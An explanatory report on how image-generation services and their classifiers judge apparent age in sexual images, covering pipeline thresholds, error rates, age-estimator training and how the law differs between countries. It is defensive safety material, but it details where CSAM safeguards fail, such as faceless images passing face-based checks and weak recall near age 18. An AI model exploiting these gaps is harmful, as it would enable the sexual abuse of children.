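# Estimating apparent age in AI-generated sexual images: how safety classifiers do it, where they err, and what that means for adult-content policies

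## Why image generators have to judge how old someone looks

An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Video generators turn prompts into video, and many services also edit photographs that users upload. Some companies that run these services allow sexual content when everyone depicted is an adult, some allow a little of it, and some ban it altogether. All of them have to keep out sexual images of people under 18, which are usually called child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, though the legal definition varies by country.

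That rule is hard to apply to a generated person, who has no birth date. Age can only be judged from appearance, and much of that judging is done by an output classifier, a model that checks a generated image or video before the user sees it. Toddlers are easy to classify, but a face that one viewer puts at 16 and another at 22 is hard, and a service that permits adult content will encounter many such faces.

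### Where the checks sit

A service can screen the prompt, any photograph the user uploads, and the finished picture. OpenAI screens all three in ChatGPT Images 2.0, according to the product's April 2026 system card (a safety document that accompanies a release). It tests these checks together, using prompts it designed to break its rules.

Screening the prompt takes little compute because it happens before the generator draws anything, but it catches only what the user puts into words. Many prompts mention no age, and the generator still has to draw a person of some age. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that offenders also disguise their requests, and that most organisations have no lawful access to the material an accurate classifier would have to learn from.

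Uploads can be checked with hash matching, an older tool that compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. OpenAI uses it alongside a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Hash matching can't detect a newly generated picture, because its fingerprint isn't on any list. For unseen material, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends classifiers, which assess what is visible in the picture.

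### Why clean training data does not settle it

Keeping CSAM out of a generator's training data may not stop the generator from producing it, because generators can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of cats and pictures of spacesuits can draw a cat in a spacesuit. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and lawful adult pornography may combine the two. Kale and colleagues call this concept fusion and list its prevention among 15 open research problems.

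One response is to keep children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content. Thorn and other organisations recommend this, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the children. Training sets can run to billions of images, so missing 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in the data.

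They then trained generators on filtered data. Because making CSAM is illegal, they instead measured how hard it was to generate a lawful stand-in, an image of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this harder, but at most 12 attempts were enough to get such an image with high probability.

The filtering also made the models worse at drawing young women in response to prompts for "woman" or "mother". One plausible reason is that the detectors had removed many young adults along with the children. If so, filters for training data have the same difficulty as output classifiers in telling people just under 18 from those just over it, and cleaning the data does not avoid the problem.

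### Three meanings of age

The age of a person in an image can mean three things. Chronological age is the time since a real person's birth. Apparent age is how old the person in the image looks, as judged by viewers or a model. Stated age is the age that a prompt, caption or story gives a depicted character. All three can differ, as when a real woman of 24 looks 17 in a photograph whose caption gives her age as 21.

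A generated woman has no chronological age. She may have a stated age, if someone has supplied one, and she has an apparent age, which is how old she looks to viewers. Anyone can assign a stated age, and the picture need not match it. Apparent age is at least based on the picture, but it varies from viewer to viewer. Researchers who test an age estimator on photographs of real people can compare each estimate with a birth date, but for generated people they can only compare it with other estimates.

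Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering changed the age of the children that a model generated. These children have no actual age, so they asked human raters to estimate how old the children looked. The raters judged children from filtered models to be at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

### Three hard cases

Most pictures are easy to judge because nearly every viewer would put the subject on the same side of 18. The hard cases are age-ambiguous images, whose subjects reasonable viewers could place on either side, and images whose subjects are adults by one meaning of age but minors by another.

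Some people aged 18 or over look young enough that many viewers would take them for minors. A real person can prove their age with identification, but a generated person can't. Suppose a user asks for a photorealistic picture of a 25-year-old woman and the generator returns someone who looks 17 to half the people who see her. No further fact would settle whether she is an adult who looks young or a minor with the wrong label, so the service has to pick a rule. Going by stated age will release pictures that look like CSAM to anyone who hasn't read the prompt, while going by apparent age will refuse some users who sincerely asked for an adult.

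Stylized images are drawings, cartoons, anime and anything else that does not look like a photograph. Artists simplify or exaggerate the features people use to judge age in a photograph, so apparent age is often unclear. Stated age tends to carry more weight, since a character may come from a story that gives her an age, whether or not the drawing suggests it. The law is also less uniform than it is for realistic images. In the United Kingdom, stylized sexual images of children are illegal but belong to a separate category from realistic ones, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. Elsewhere, Creţu and colleagues note, the legal status of fictional depictions varies.

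Unlike a generated person, a real adult in an edited photograph has a chronological age, but the service usually doesn't know it and has to estimate it from the upload. The edit may then make the person look younger, so that a real adult appears to be a minor. Even a correct age estimate would not make the picture acceptable, because the person may never have agreed to it. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after reports that users could get it to sexualise photographs of women and children. According to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), the new limits covered edits that put people in revealing clothes and, in countries where they are illegal, similar generated images of real people. Such a rule depends on whether the person is real, so it works without an age estimate but doesn't cover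 images of people who do not exist.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an image of an adult that the classifier labels as showing a minor. A false negative is an image of a minor that it labels as showing only adults or no one. As an invented example, suppose a service checks 10,000 sexual images and 100 of them show minors.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a minor | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
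| Shows only adults | 210 (false positives) | 9,690 | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all checked images that show minors, here 1%. Recall is the share of images of minors that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that show minors, here 90 out of 300, or 30%. Most flagged images show adults despite the high recall, because so many more of the checked images show adults than minors.

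Companies tend to publish one of these numbers without the others. In November 2026 OpenAI released a free CSAM classifier for vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from several partners that tried it early. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is a precision. SafetyKit found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a recall. These figures can't be combined into 90% recall at 72% precision, because they come from different companies and different images. They also measure CSAM detection as a whole, so a wrong flag may mean that the classifier misjudged someone's age or that it took an innocent picture for a sexual one.

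OpenAI's own comparison is easier to interpret because it compares two classifiers directly. OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing one and find about the same number of abusive ones. Recall would therefore stay roughly level, and precision would nearly double, because about the same number of true finds is divided by 52% as many flags.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can work out precision by checking the flagged images, but measuring recall requires knowing what the classifier let through. A shared set of test images with known answers would be the natural solution, but Kale and colleagues report that no such public benchmark exists, because the law restricts access to CSAM and forbids making it on purpose. The "shows a minor" row in the table also assumes that somebody knows which images belong there. For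 generated people, viewers can only judge apparent age, so the error rate for people who look about 18 partly measures how far the classifier disagrees with a particular group of viewers.

### How much of this material there is

The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The IWF's annual data put the 2025 figure at 4,586, a difference too small to affect the comparison. These counts cover only photorealistic still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (IWF, 2026) gives a 2025 total of 8,029, including videos. The number of videos has grown fastest, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

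AI-generated images were still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. The IWF counts what its analysts find online, so this 1% is not a base rate in the sense used above. Its figures don't show how many images generators produced, how many of those were sexual, or how many a classifier stopped. Some of the AI-generated images will have come from open models that offenders run on their own computers, where no company's output classifier checks them.

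Most of the images from the first half of 2026 showed children between 7 and 13, well below 18. Age-ambiguous images are probably left out of the figures more often than others, because analysts count an image only once they are satisfied that it meets the legal definition. The IWF's figures are therefore good evidence of a serious and growing problem with images of young children, but weak evidence of how many images fall in the age range where classifiers struggle.

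### Who pays for a mistake

False negatives harm children. Some of the children depicted are real. The IWF often sees new AI images of known abuse victims, whose photographs offenders have used to train models. Other children have had ordinary pictures of themselves altered. In the first six months of 2026, British children made 420 reports about nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports may not all involve AI. When the child is invented, the harm is less direct, but Creţu and colleagues point out that such images can hinder investigations into real abuse and may make sexual exploitation of children seem more normal.

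False positives affect adults and can lead to more than a refused picture. When ChatGPT's systems flag an attempt to obtain abusive material, the service removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account and a report to law enforcement, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. A mistaken flag could therefore have grave consequences for someone who asked for a picture of an adult. Adults who look young face a higher risk of this when they use their own photographs. False positives also burden reviewers, who would have to open 300 images to confirm 90 in the example above. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder.

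## Which age counts in law: real, apparent or depicted

Laws differ on which age counts, so a service deciding between stated age and apparent age has no single legal test to follow. Depending on the country, a court may go by chronological age, apparent age or the age at which the picture presents someone. Some countries apply one test to photographs and another to generated pictures. Many statutes still use the older term "child pornography" for CSAM.

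### Why American law dropped "appears to be"

American law first addressed sexual images of real children. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of minors even when the images were not legally obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them harms the child again. Osborne v. Ohio (1990) extended this to possession at home. Both rulings rest on the real child in the image, so chronological age counted.

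The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 went much further, covering any picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. This included computer-generated children and adult performers who looked young. The Act gave defendants a defence if they could show that every performer was an adult and that they had not marketed the material as showing minors. But people charged only with possession couldn't use this defence (Congressional Research Service, 2003), so in principle someone could go to prison for owning a film in which every performer was an adult.

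A trade association for the adult-film industry challenged the Act. Its members said they never used minors, but they feared that a jury might think some of their performers looked under 18. On 16 April 2002, in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition, the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" provision. In an opinion available on FindLaw, the majority reasoned that these images record no crime and that making them creates no victims. The majority also noted that, in Ferber, the Court had said a director who needed a young character could cast "a person over the statutory age who perhaps looked younger". The ban would have removed this alternative, on which the earlier ruling relied.

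The Court also struck down a ban on material marketed in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor. Under that ban, a film could have been illegal because of its title or trailer, whatever it contained.

Justice O'Connor dissented in part. She agreed that Congress could not ban pornography made with youthful-looking adults, but she would have upheld the ban on computer-generated images of children by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from". Congress adopted nearly the same words a year later.

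### The present American definition

The PROTECT Act of 30 April 2003 produced the definition now in force, section 2256(8) of Title 18, which stands in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*. A sexually explicit image can qualify in any of these ways:

- (A) its production involved a real minor;
- (B) it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is "indistinguishable" from, that of a minor;
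- (C) someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in the conduct.

An image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The person must therefore look both under 18 and real, but an age estimator measures only apparent age. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

Section 2252A(c) limits subparagraph (B) by giving defendants a defence if they prove that the performers were real people who were all adults at the time, or that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. Since 2003 this defence has covered possession too. A youthful-looking real performer's chronological age therefore overrides their apparent age if the defendant can prove it. If the person depicted is wholly generated, the defendant can argue that no minor took part. It is less clear whether the defence applies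 if the generator learned from photographs of real children, because the provision does not define what it means to use a minor in producing an image.

Defendants charged under subparagraph (C) cannot use the defence that no actual minor was used, and this has probably been the more useful provision against AI images. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes that most of the federal AI cases its author had seen involved altered pictures of actual children. An "identifiable minor" may be an adult by now, if somebody used a picture from that person's childhood. Prosecutors must show that the person is recognisable but don't have to prove who it is.

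Stated age has a limited role. After losing in Ashcroft, Congress created an offence aimed at people who promote, distribute or solicit material as child pornography, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Williams Brief (Merits)*. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2008. Someone who advertises a picture as showing a real 15-year-old can commit this offence even if the woman in the picture is 30. But a caption giving the subject's age as 30 will not protect a picture that ordinary viewers would take for a photograph of a child.

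### Drawings and the obscenity route

Drawings fall under a different American statute, section 1466A of Title 18, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, which Congress passed in the same 2003 Act. It covers visual depictions of any kind, explicitly including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the minor exists.

In its main form, the offence requires that the image depict a minor in sexually explicit conduct and that it be obscene. Under Miller v. California (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals as a whole to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Even a perfect classifier estimate of a drawn character's age would therefore not be enough to determine whether the drawing was illegal.

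Section 1466A also has a second branch, which still uses the phrase "appears to be". It covers a narrower list of graphic acts and requires that the material lack serious value, but not that it meet the rest of the obscenity test. Courts have split over whether that is enough to make the branch constitutional after Ashcroft. A federal district court in Iowa held it unconstitutional in United States v. Handley (2008), a case about manga. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar challenge in United States v. Dean (2011).

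The obscenity branch of section 1466A has stronger constitutional support. The Eighth Circuit has upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, reasoning that the Constitution does not protect obscenity whether or not the children depicted are real. But the section provides no method for deciding how old a drawn character is, so a jury may have to weigh the character's appearance against any age given in the story.

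### The Anderegg case

The leading American case on wholly generated images concerns Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors say that he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers, to make realistic sexual images of prepubescent children, and that he sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images under section 1466A, and with transferring obscene material to a minor. The case is important because it concerns how far the government can go when no real child is involved. Apparent age is not in dispute, since nobody argues that the depicted children could pass for adults.

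In 2025 the trial court dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The Seventh Circuit upheld that decision on 25 August 2026. Judge Lee (2026), writing for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, relied on Stanley v. Georgia, a 1969 ruling that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. Osborne had made an exception for CSAM, but only to protect the real children in it.

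The government argued that the court should extend the exception because offenders could use generated images to groom children, the images might make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that any given picture was real. According to the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Supreme Court had already rejected each of these arguments in 2002. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying such an old precedent to present-day generators, but as a lower court they had to follow it.

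Two of the three judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found CSAM in a major training dataset, so generators might create demand for images of real abuse to train on. If someone could show this, the reasoning of *Osborne* might apply after all. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, the commentator Clay Calvert (2026) also argued in November that the Supreme Court should clarify the law.

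The ruling changes little for a company that runs a generator. It covers one defendant's possession at home, and the production and distribution charges survived. Stanley does not protect supplying obscene material to others, and a hosted image service supplies pictures to others.

### The European Union: apparent age, with an optional exception

The EU's rule is close to the one the American court rejected. Directive 2011/93 sets minimum criminal rules that member states must write into their own law. It defines a child as anyone under 18, and its definition of child pornography includes sexual depictions of "any person appearing to be a child" as well as "realistic images of a child".

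Article 5(7) lets each member state decide whether the offences apply when the person who appears to be a child was in fact 18 or older at the time. So the EU starts from apparent age but allows national governments to take real age into account. It is hard to see how anyone could invoke this exception for a generated person, who has no real age.

The directive's provision on realistic images doesn't require member states to ban unrealistic cartoons, though they may. Article 5(8) also lets them exempt realistic images that a producer makes and keeps solely for private use, as long as the producer used no pornographic material showing real or apparent children and there is no risk of the images spreading.

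The Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in February 2024, and the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced a deal with the member states on 22 June 2026. The deal would make it a crime to design or adapt AI systems to produce CSAM, or to distribute such systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*. Acquiring, possessing or distributing such a system could bring up to two years in prison, according to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati*. The deal still needed formal approval when the negotiators announced it, after which member states would have three years to change their criminal codes. For now, courts in the EU are applying national laws based on the 2011 directive.

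The EU is also regulating the generators through its AI Act. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to ban AI services that generate CSAM or produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to 24.hu's *EU az élen* (2026). Parliament approved the ban in June. Providers would therefore need a way to stop CSAM before it reaches users. This makes age judgments part of complying with product regulation, whereas the directive is mainly a matter for police and courts.

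### The United Kingdom: the impression a picture gives

In England and Wales, the test depends on how the image was made. For an ordinary photograph, the test under the Protection of Children Act 1978 is whether the person was actually under 18, which a court may infer from the evidence as a whole. A 1994 amendment added "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the predominant impression even though some of the physical characteristics are an adult's.

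Two pictures that look alike can therefore be treated differently in law. A sexual photograph of a 22-year-old who could pass for 16 is lawful under the 1978 Act because she is 22. If a generator produces an indistinguishable picture of a woman who does not exist, the only test of age is the impression she gives, even if the prompt asked for a 22-year-old.

The "predominant impression" wording is also a problem for classifiers that estimate age from a face, because a court considers the whole picture. An image might still count as showing a child if the face is childlike but the body is adult, or if the face looks adult but everything else suggests a child.

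The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 deals with drawings and other images that don't look like photographs. Section 62 makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image of a child", and section 65 uses the same impression test and explicitly includes imaginary children. The image must also be pornographic, be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and either show one of a list of sexual acts or focus on certain parts of the body. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with ten for making an indecent pseudo-photograph. A realistic picture only has to be indecent, so misjudging whether an image counts as photographic could matter as much as misjudging age.

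Depicted age differs from apparent age when a performer who plainly looks adult plays a child. Such a picture would not normally give the impression that the performer is a child, so neither Act clearly covers it. The British Board of Film Classification nevertheless refuses to certify pornography likely to encourage an interest in abuse, and its guidelines mention adults who role-play as children. That standard applies to films sold on disc, but in February 2025 Baroness Bertin's independent review of pornography recommended applying it online too. A service that followed it would need to check scripts and captions, because the performer might look unmistakably adult in the picture.

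### Canada, Australia, Germany and Japan

Canada's Criminal Code covers visual representations of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18. In R. v. Sharpe (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada read this to include imaginary people, including those in drawings. It also made the test objective, so the question is whether a reasonable observer would see the person as under 18, not what the artist intended. The law may therefore cover a picture of a youthful-looking adult if it presents her as a minor. Defendants who say they believed she was an adult must have taken all reasonable steps to avoid depicting her as under 18. The Court protected works of the imagination that people create and keep only for themselves, and the Code has a defence for legitimate purposes such as art and science.

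Australian federal law uses "appears to be", the phrase that the American court struck down. It covers material depicting a person, "or a representation of a person", who is or appears to be under 18, if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances. In 2008 a New South Wales judge upheld a conviction over sexual cartoons of child characters from *The Simpsons*, holding that the characters, though plainly unrealistic, could count as depictions of persons.

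Section 184b of Germany's criminal code covers children under 14, and section 184c covers minors aged 14 to 17. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that section 184c applies to adult performers who look like teenagers only when an observer would clearly take them for minors. Doubt about whether a performer is 18 is not enough. Possessing realistic fictional images is illegal if they show a child under 14, but for 14- to 17-year-olds the possession offence covers only depictions of real events. German possession law is therefore narrowest in the age range where classifiers have most difficulty.

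Japanese law is the furthest from the apparent-age approach. The country's 1999 law on child pornography protects real people under 18, so it doesn't cover drawn characters or adults who look young. In 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a conviction for computer graphics, but the defendant had based them on photographs of a real girl. General obscenity law can apply to sexual drawings, whatever age the characters seem to be.

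### Testing a generator without breaking the law

The direct way to test whether a generator will produce CSAM is to prompt it for some and look at the results, but in most of these countries that risks committing the crime the test is meant to prevent. Section 1466A in the United States makes no exception for safety research. Its only built-in defence covers people who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and it does not apply to producing images. English law makes some allowance for people who need to make an image to prevent or investigate crime, but routine product testing does not clearly qualify.

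New offences aimed at AI could make this harder. The EU deal would punish possessing instructions for producing CSAM, which The Brussels Times reports would include prompts. A safety team's collection of test prompts would seem to qualify unless the final text or national law exempts it.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment under which ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate CSAM. Without such authorisation, researchers have to use lawful stand-ins, as Creţu and colleagues did, and can't measure how often a generator would produce the illegal material.

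### The hard cases in four jurisdictions

Several of these tests depend on how an image would look to an imagined viewer, called an ordinary person or a reasonable observer. None of them specifies what percentage of real viewers must agree, or an estimated age at which an image becomes illegal. If half of viewers think a generated woman looks 17, a court still has to decide what the imagined viewer would think, and a criminal court should convict only if it is sure. The table applies the laws to the hard cases from the previous section, assuming each image is sexually explicit.

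| | United States | European Union (2011 directive) | England and Wales | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic generated woman, stated age 25, who looks 17 to half of viewers | Illegal if an ordinary viewer would conclude she is an actual minor, though proof that no real minor was used is a defence; also illegal to produce or distribute if she is a minor in the jury's eyes and the image is obscene | Covered if she looks like a child; she has no real age with which to claim the adult exception | Illegal if the predominant impression is of a child; the stated age does not settle it | Illegal if a reasonable observer would see her as under 18 |
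| Drawing of a character who looks under 18 | Outside the "indistinguishable" test; illegal to produce or distribute if obscene, but the Seventh Circuit protected possession at home | The provision on fictional children covers only realistic images; national laws vary | Illegal to possess if it is pornographic, obscene or grossly offensive, and has the listed content | Illegal, with exceptions for legitimate purposes and for private works of the imagination |
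| Photograph of a real adult, edited so that she looks under 18 | May be "indistinguishable" from an image of a minor, but proof that no minor was used is a defence | Covered, unless the member state exempts people who were in fact adults | The impression test applies, so her real age is no defence | Illegal if the picture depicts her as under 18, whatever her real age |

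## How a classifier estimates age and decides what to block

Under most of the laws just described, the outcome depends on how an ordinary viewer would perceive an image. A service that checks images as it generates them relies instead on software that gives each image a numerical score, and the company has to choose the score at which the service blocks an image.

### From a picture to a flag

Most systems that look for minors in pictures start with faces. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, describe the usual workflow: a face detector finds each face, and an age estimator then gives each one an age. To look for CSAM, a system also has to judge whether the picture is sexual. Morais, Fidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Cribado de CSAM basado en visión artificial*, built a complete pipeline for screening large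 image collections. It works like this:

1. A face detector finds every face in the picture and crops it.
2. An age estimator gives each cropped face an age.
3. A separate classifier takes the whole picture and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be pornographic.
4. The system flags the picture if any face has an estimated age under 20 and the pornography score is above 0.6.

Suppose a picture shows two people with estimated ages of 31 and 19, and its pornography score is 0.9. A sexual picture is illegal if anyone in it is a minor, so the system uses only the lowest age estimate. It flags the picture because 19 is below the age threshold of 20 and 0.9 is above the pornography threshold of 0.6. Creţu and colleagues applied the same rule, with an age threshold of 18, to the detectors they tested for cleaning training data.

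As a side effect, the rule produces false positives more often for pictures of several adults than for pictures of one. If an estimator wrongly puts 16% of 22-year-olds below 18 and its errors are independent, a picture of two 22-year-olds has a 29% chance of a false positive and a picture of three has a 41% chance.

A pipeline that relies on faces also can't estimate age when it doesn't detect a face. Morais and colleagues' system passes such pictures whatever their pornography score. This saves time, but they call the risk unacceptable in a working system and suggest having a person review these pictures instead. The law doesn't require a visible face. Some estimators use more of the picture. MiVOLO, one of those that Creţu and colleagues tested, detects bodies as well as faces and estimates an age for each person, which is closer to the English impression test.

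Blocking an image only when it has both a low estimated age and a high pornography score reduces false positives. The classifier should allow a holiday photograph of a child because its pornography score is low, and a sexual picture of a 40-year-old because the estimated age is high. But requiring both also lowers recall, because a miss by either component lets a prohibited image through. If each component catches 95% of what it should, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch only about 90%.

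The age estimate matters more when a service allows adult content. A service that bans all sexual content can block on the pornography score alone, so a wrong age rarely matters. If a service allows adult content, most of the sexual pictures it generates are legitimate, but nearly all of them will meet the pornography condition. The classifier then has to rely almost entirely on the age estimate to separate lawful pictures from illegal ones.

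### What an age estimator learns to predict

An age estimator is a neural network trained on photographs of faces, each labeled with an age. The label may be the person's chronological age, calculated from their birth date and the date of the photograph, or their apparent age, which researchers get by asking several people to guess from the photograph.

ChaLearn's *APPA-REAL Database* is a public collection of 7,591 photographs with about 38 age guesses for each. It lists the person's real age, the average guess and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the guesses spread. Apparent and real age can differ greatly. *DEX* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2015) shows a 20-year-old whom viewers guessed to be 29 on average, and a 65-year-old whom they guessed to be 51.

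The guesses also depend on who is guessing, and on factors such as make-up and facial expression. *From apparent to real age* (Clapés, Bilici and colleagues, 2018) found that some of these factors push apparent age consistently above or below real age. It also found, surprisingly, that a network trained on apparent ages estimated real ages better than one trained on real ages.

The average of 38 guesses is very stable. ChaLearn gives it a standard error of 0.3 years, so another group of similar viewers would probably produce nearly the same average. But viewers can still disagree with each other. If half guess 16 and half guess 22, the average will be about 19 however many people take part, and anyone who looks only at the average will count the person as an adult. The standard deviation is worth keeping because it would show this disagreement.

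Kireev and colleagues collected a yes-or-no label instead. Two of the researchers went through 10,000 pictures and marked each one as showing a child if they thought, from appearance alone, that someone in it was more likely than not to be under 18. After discussing their differences, they still disagreed about only 63 pictures. Most pictures are easy to judge, and the researchers left out the 63 disputed ones when they tested detectors, so the tests provide little evidence of how well detectors handle age-ambiguous images.

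### From a probability for each age to a single number

DEX, which won a 2015 competition on apparent age with 115 registered teams, shows how a network can arrive at an estimate. It has 101 outputs, one for each age from 0 to 100. Each output is a probability, and together they add up to 1. The estimated age is their weighted mean:

estimated age = (0 × p_0) + (1 × p_1) + … + (100 × p_100)

For example, if the network gives a probability of 0.2 to age 16, 0.5 to age 19 and 0.3 to age 23, the estimate is the weighted mean, 3.2 + 9.5 + 6.9 = 19.6 years. Rothe and colleagues also tried picking the most probable age and training a network to output one number directly, but the weighted mean was slightly more accurate than either.

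Apparent-age labels are expensive to collect, and the competition supplied fewer than 5,000 labelled pictures. Rothe and colleagues therefore trained the network first on about 260,000 photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia of celebrities whose real ages they could calculate, and then on the competition's pictures. Adding the first step cut the average error from 6.1 years to 3.2.

A network can also learn the spread of guesses directly. *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation* (2020) describes a training penalty with two parts:

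L = −Σ p_k ln(q_k) + λ |Σ q_k a_k − y|

Here p_k is the label's probability for age a_k, q_k is the network's, and y is the labelled age. The part before the plus sign grows as the network's probabilities move away from the label's. The part after it is the gap in years between the network's weighted mean and the labelled age, and λ sets how much that gap counts. Training reduces both parts, which pushes the mean and spread of the network's probabilities towards those of the label.

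The 2015 competition took account of the spread when it scored entries. For an estimate x, an average guess μ and a standard deviation σ, the error was

1 − exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. Being three years out costs 0.68 if the viewers' guesses had a standard deviation of two years, but only 0.16 if it was five. This seems a fair way to compare estimators, since nobody can be very precise about a face that divides viewers. But the penalty is lightest on exactly the faces that give a service most trouble, so a good score is weak evidence that an estimator handles them well.

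The weighted mean can hide uncertainty too. If a network puts half its probability for a face on age 16 and half on 24, the estimate is 20, the same as for a face where it puts all the probability on 20. A threshold of 18 would pass both faces, even though the network gave the first a 50% chance of being a minor's.

One solution is to add up the probabilities for ages 0 to 17 and act on the total. Another is to train the network to classify directly whether someone is under a given age. In *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors*, Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues (2025) gave their network one output for age and four yes-or-no outputs, for under 12, under 15, under 18 and under 21. The yes-or-no outputs proved more reliable than applying a threshold to the estimated age. During training, the researchers left out ambiguous faces near each threshold, which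 made the examples cleaner but gave the network less training on the hardest ages.

Some commercial estimators return a range of ages, and the service using them has to decide which part of the range to use. If a face is estimated at 16 to 24 and the threshold is 18, a rule based on the lowest age flags it, while a rule based on the midpoint, 20, does not. Kireev and colleagues tested both rules on Amazon's estimator with the same threshold. Using the lowest age, they caught 64.1% of pictures with children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. Using the midpoint, they caught 61.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%, about half as many.

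### Classifiers that learn from confirmed CSAM

A developer can train one classifier to recognise CSAM as a category instead of estimating age and sexual content separately. *CSAM Detection* documents such a product, which the content-moderation company Hive offers in partnership with Thorn. The software converts an image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, then permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. The classifier returns scores that add up to 1. In Hive's example, they are 0.98 for "csam", 0.01 for "pornography" and 0.01 for "other".

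None of these scores is an age, so a service can't set this classifier to treat everyone who looks under 25 as a possible minor. It can only lower the "csam" score at which it acts. A sexual image of someone who looks about 18 would probably get substantial scores for both "csam" and "pornography", but a reviewer who saw 0.45 and 0.53 wouldn't know whether the person's face, body or surroundings had produced those scores.

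Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, weigh the same trade-off. A single classifier can be very accurate if its training data is representative, but its decisions are hard to interpret. They chose to detect children and sexual content separately, partly because one component is easier to change than a whole system. Separate components are also easier to debug. When the team ran its sexual-content model on ordinary photographs, pictures with a bed tended to cause false positives.

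The main advantage of a CSAM classifier is that it learns from the kind of material it has to find. It can use anything in the picture and doesn't depend on a face detector. It may be weakest at ages just under 18, because the analysts who confirm its training images, like those behind the IWF's counts, probably leave out many images where the age is unclear.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five classifiers for previously unknown CSAM are on sale, and argues that their sellers have little incentive to publish rigorous results. General moderation tools can't replace these classifiers. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool for developers accepts both text and images, but it checks only text for sexual content involving minors.

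OpenAI's own CSAM classifier also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated, Business Standard reports. That signal could help investigators determine whether a picture shows a real child in danger. It is less useful to a company checking its own generator's output, because the company already knows those images are AI-generated.

### Models that work from a written policy

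A conventional classifier learns what to block from thousands of examples that people have sorted according to a rule. It isn't given the rule itself, so if the rule changes, someone may have to sort the examples again and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer gives the model a written policy along with the content. The model returns a decision and its reasoning, and the developer can change the policy by editing the text.

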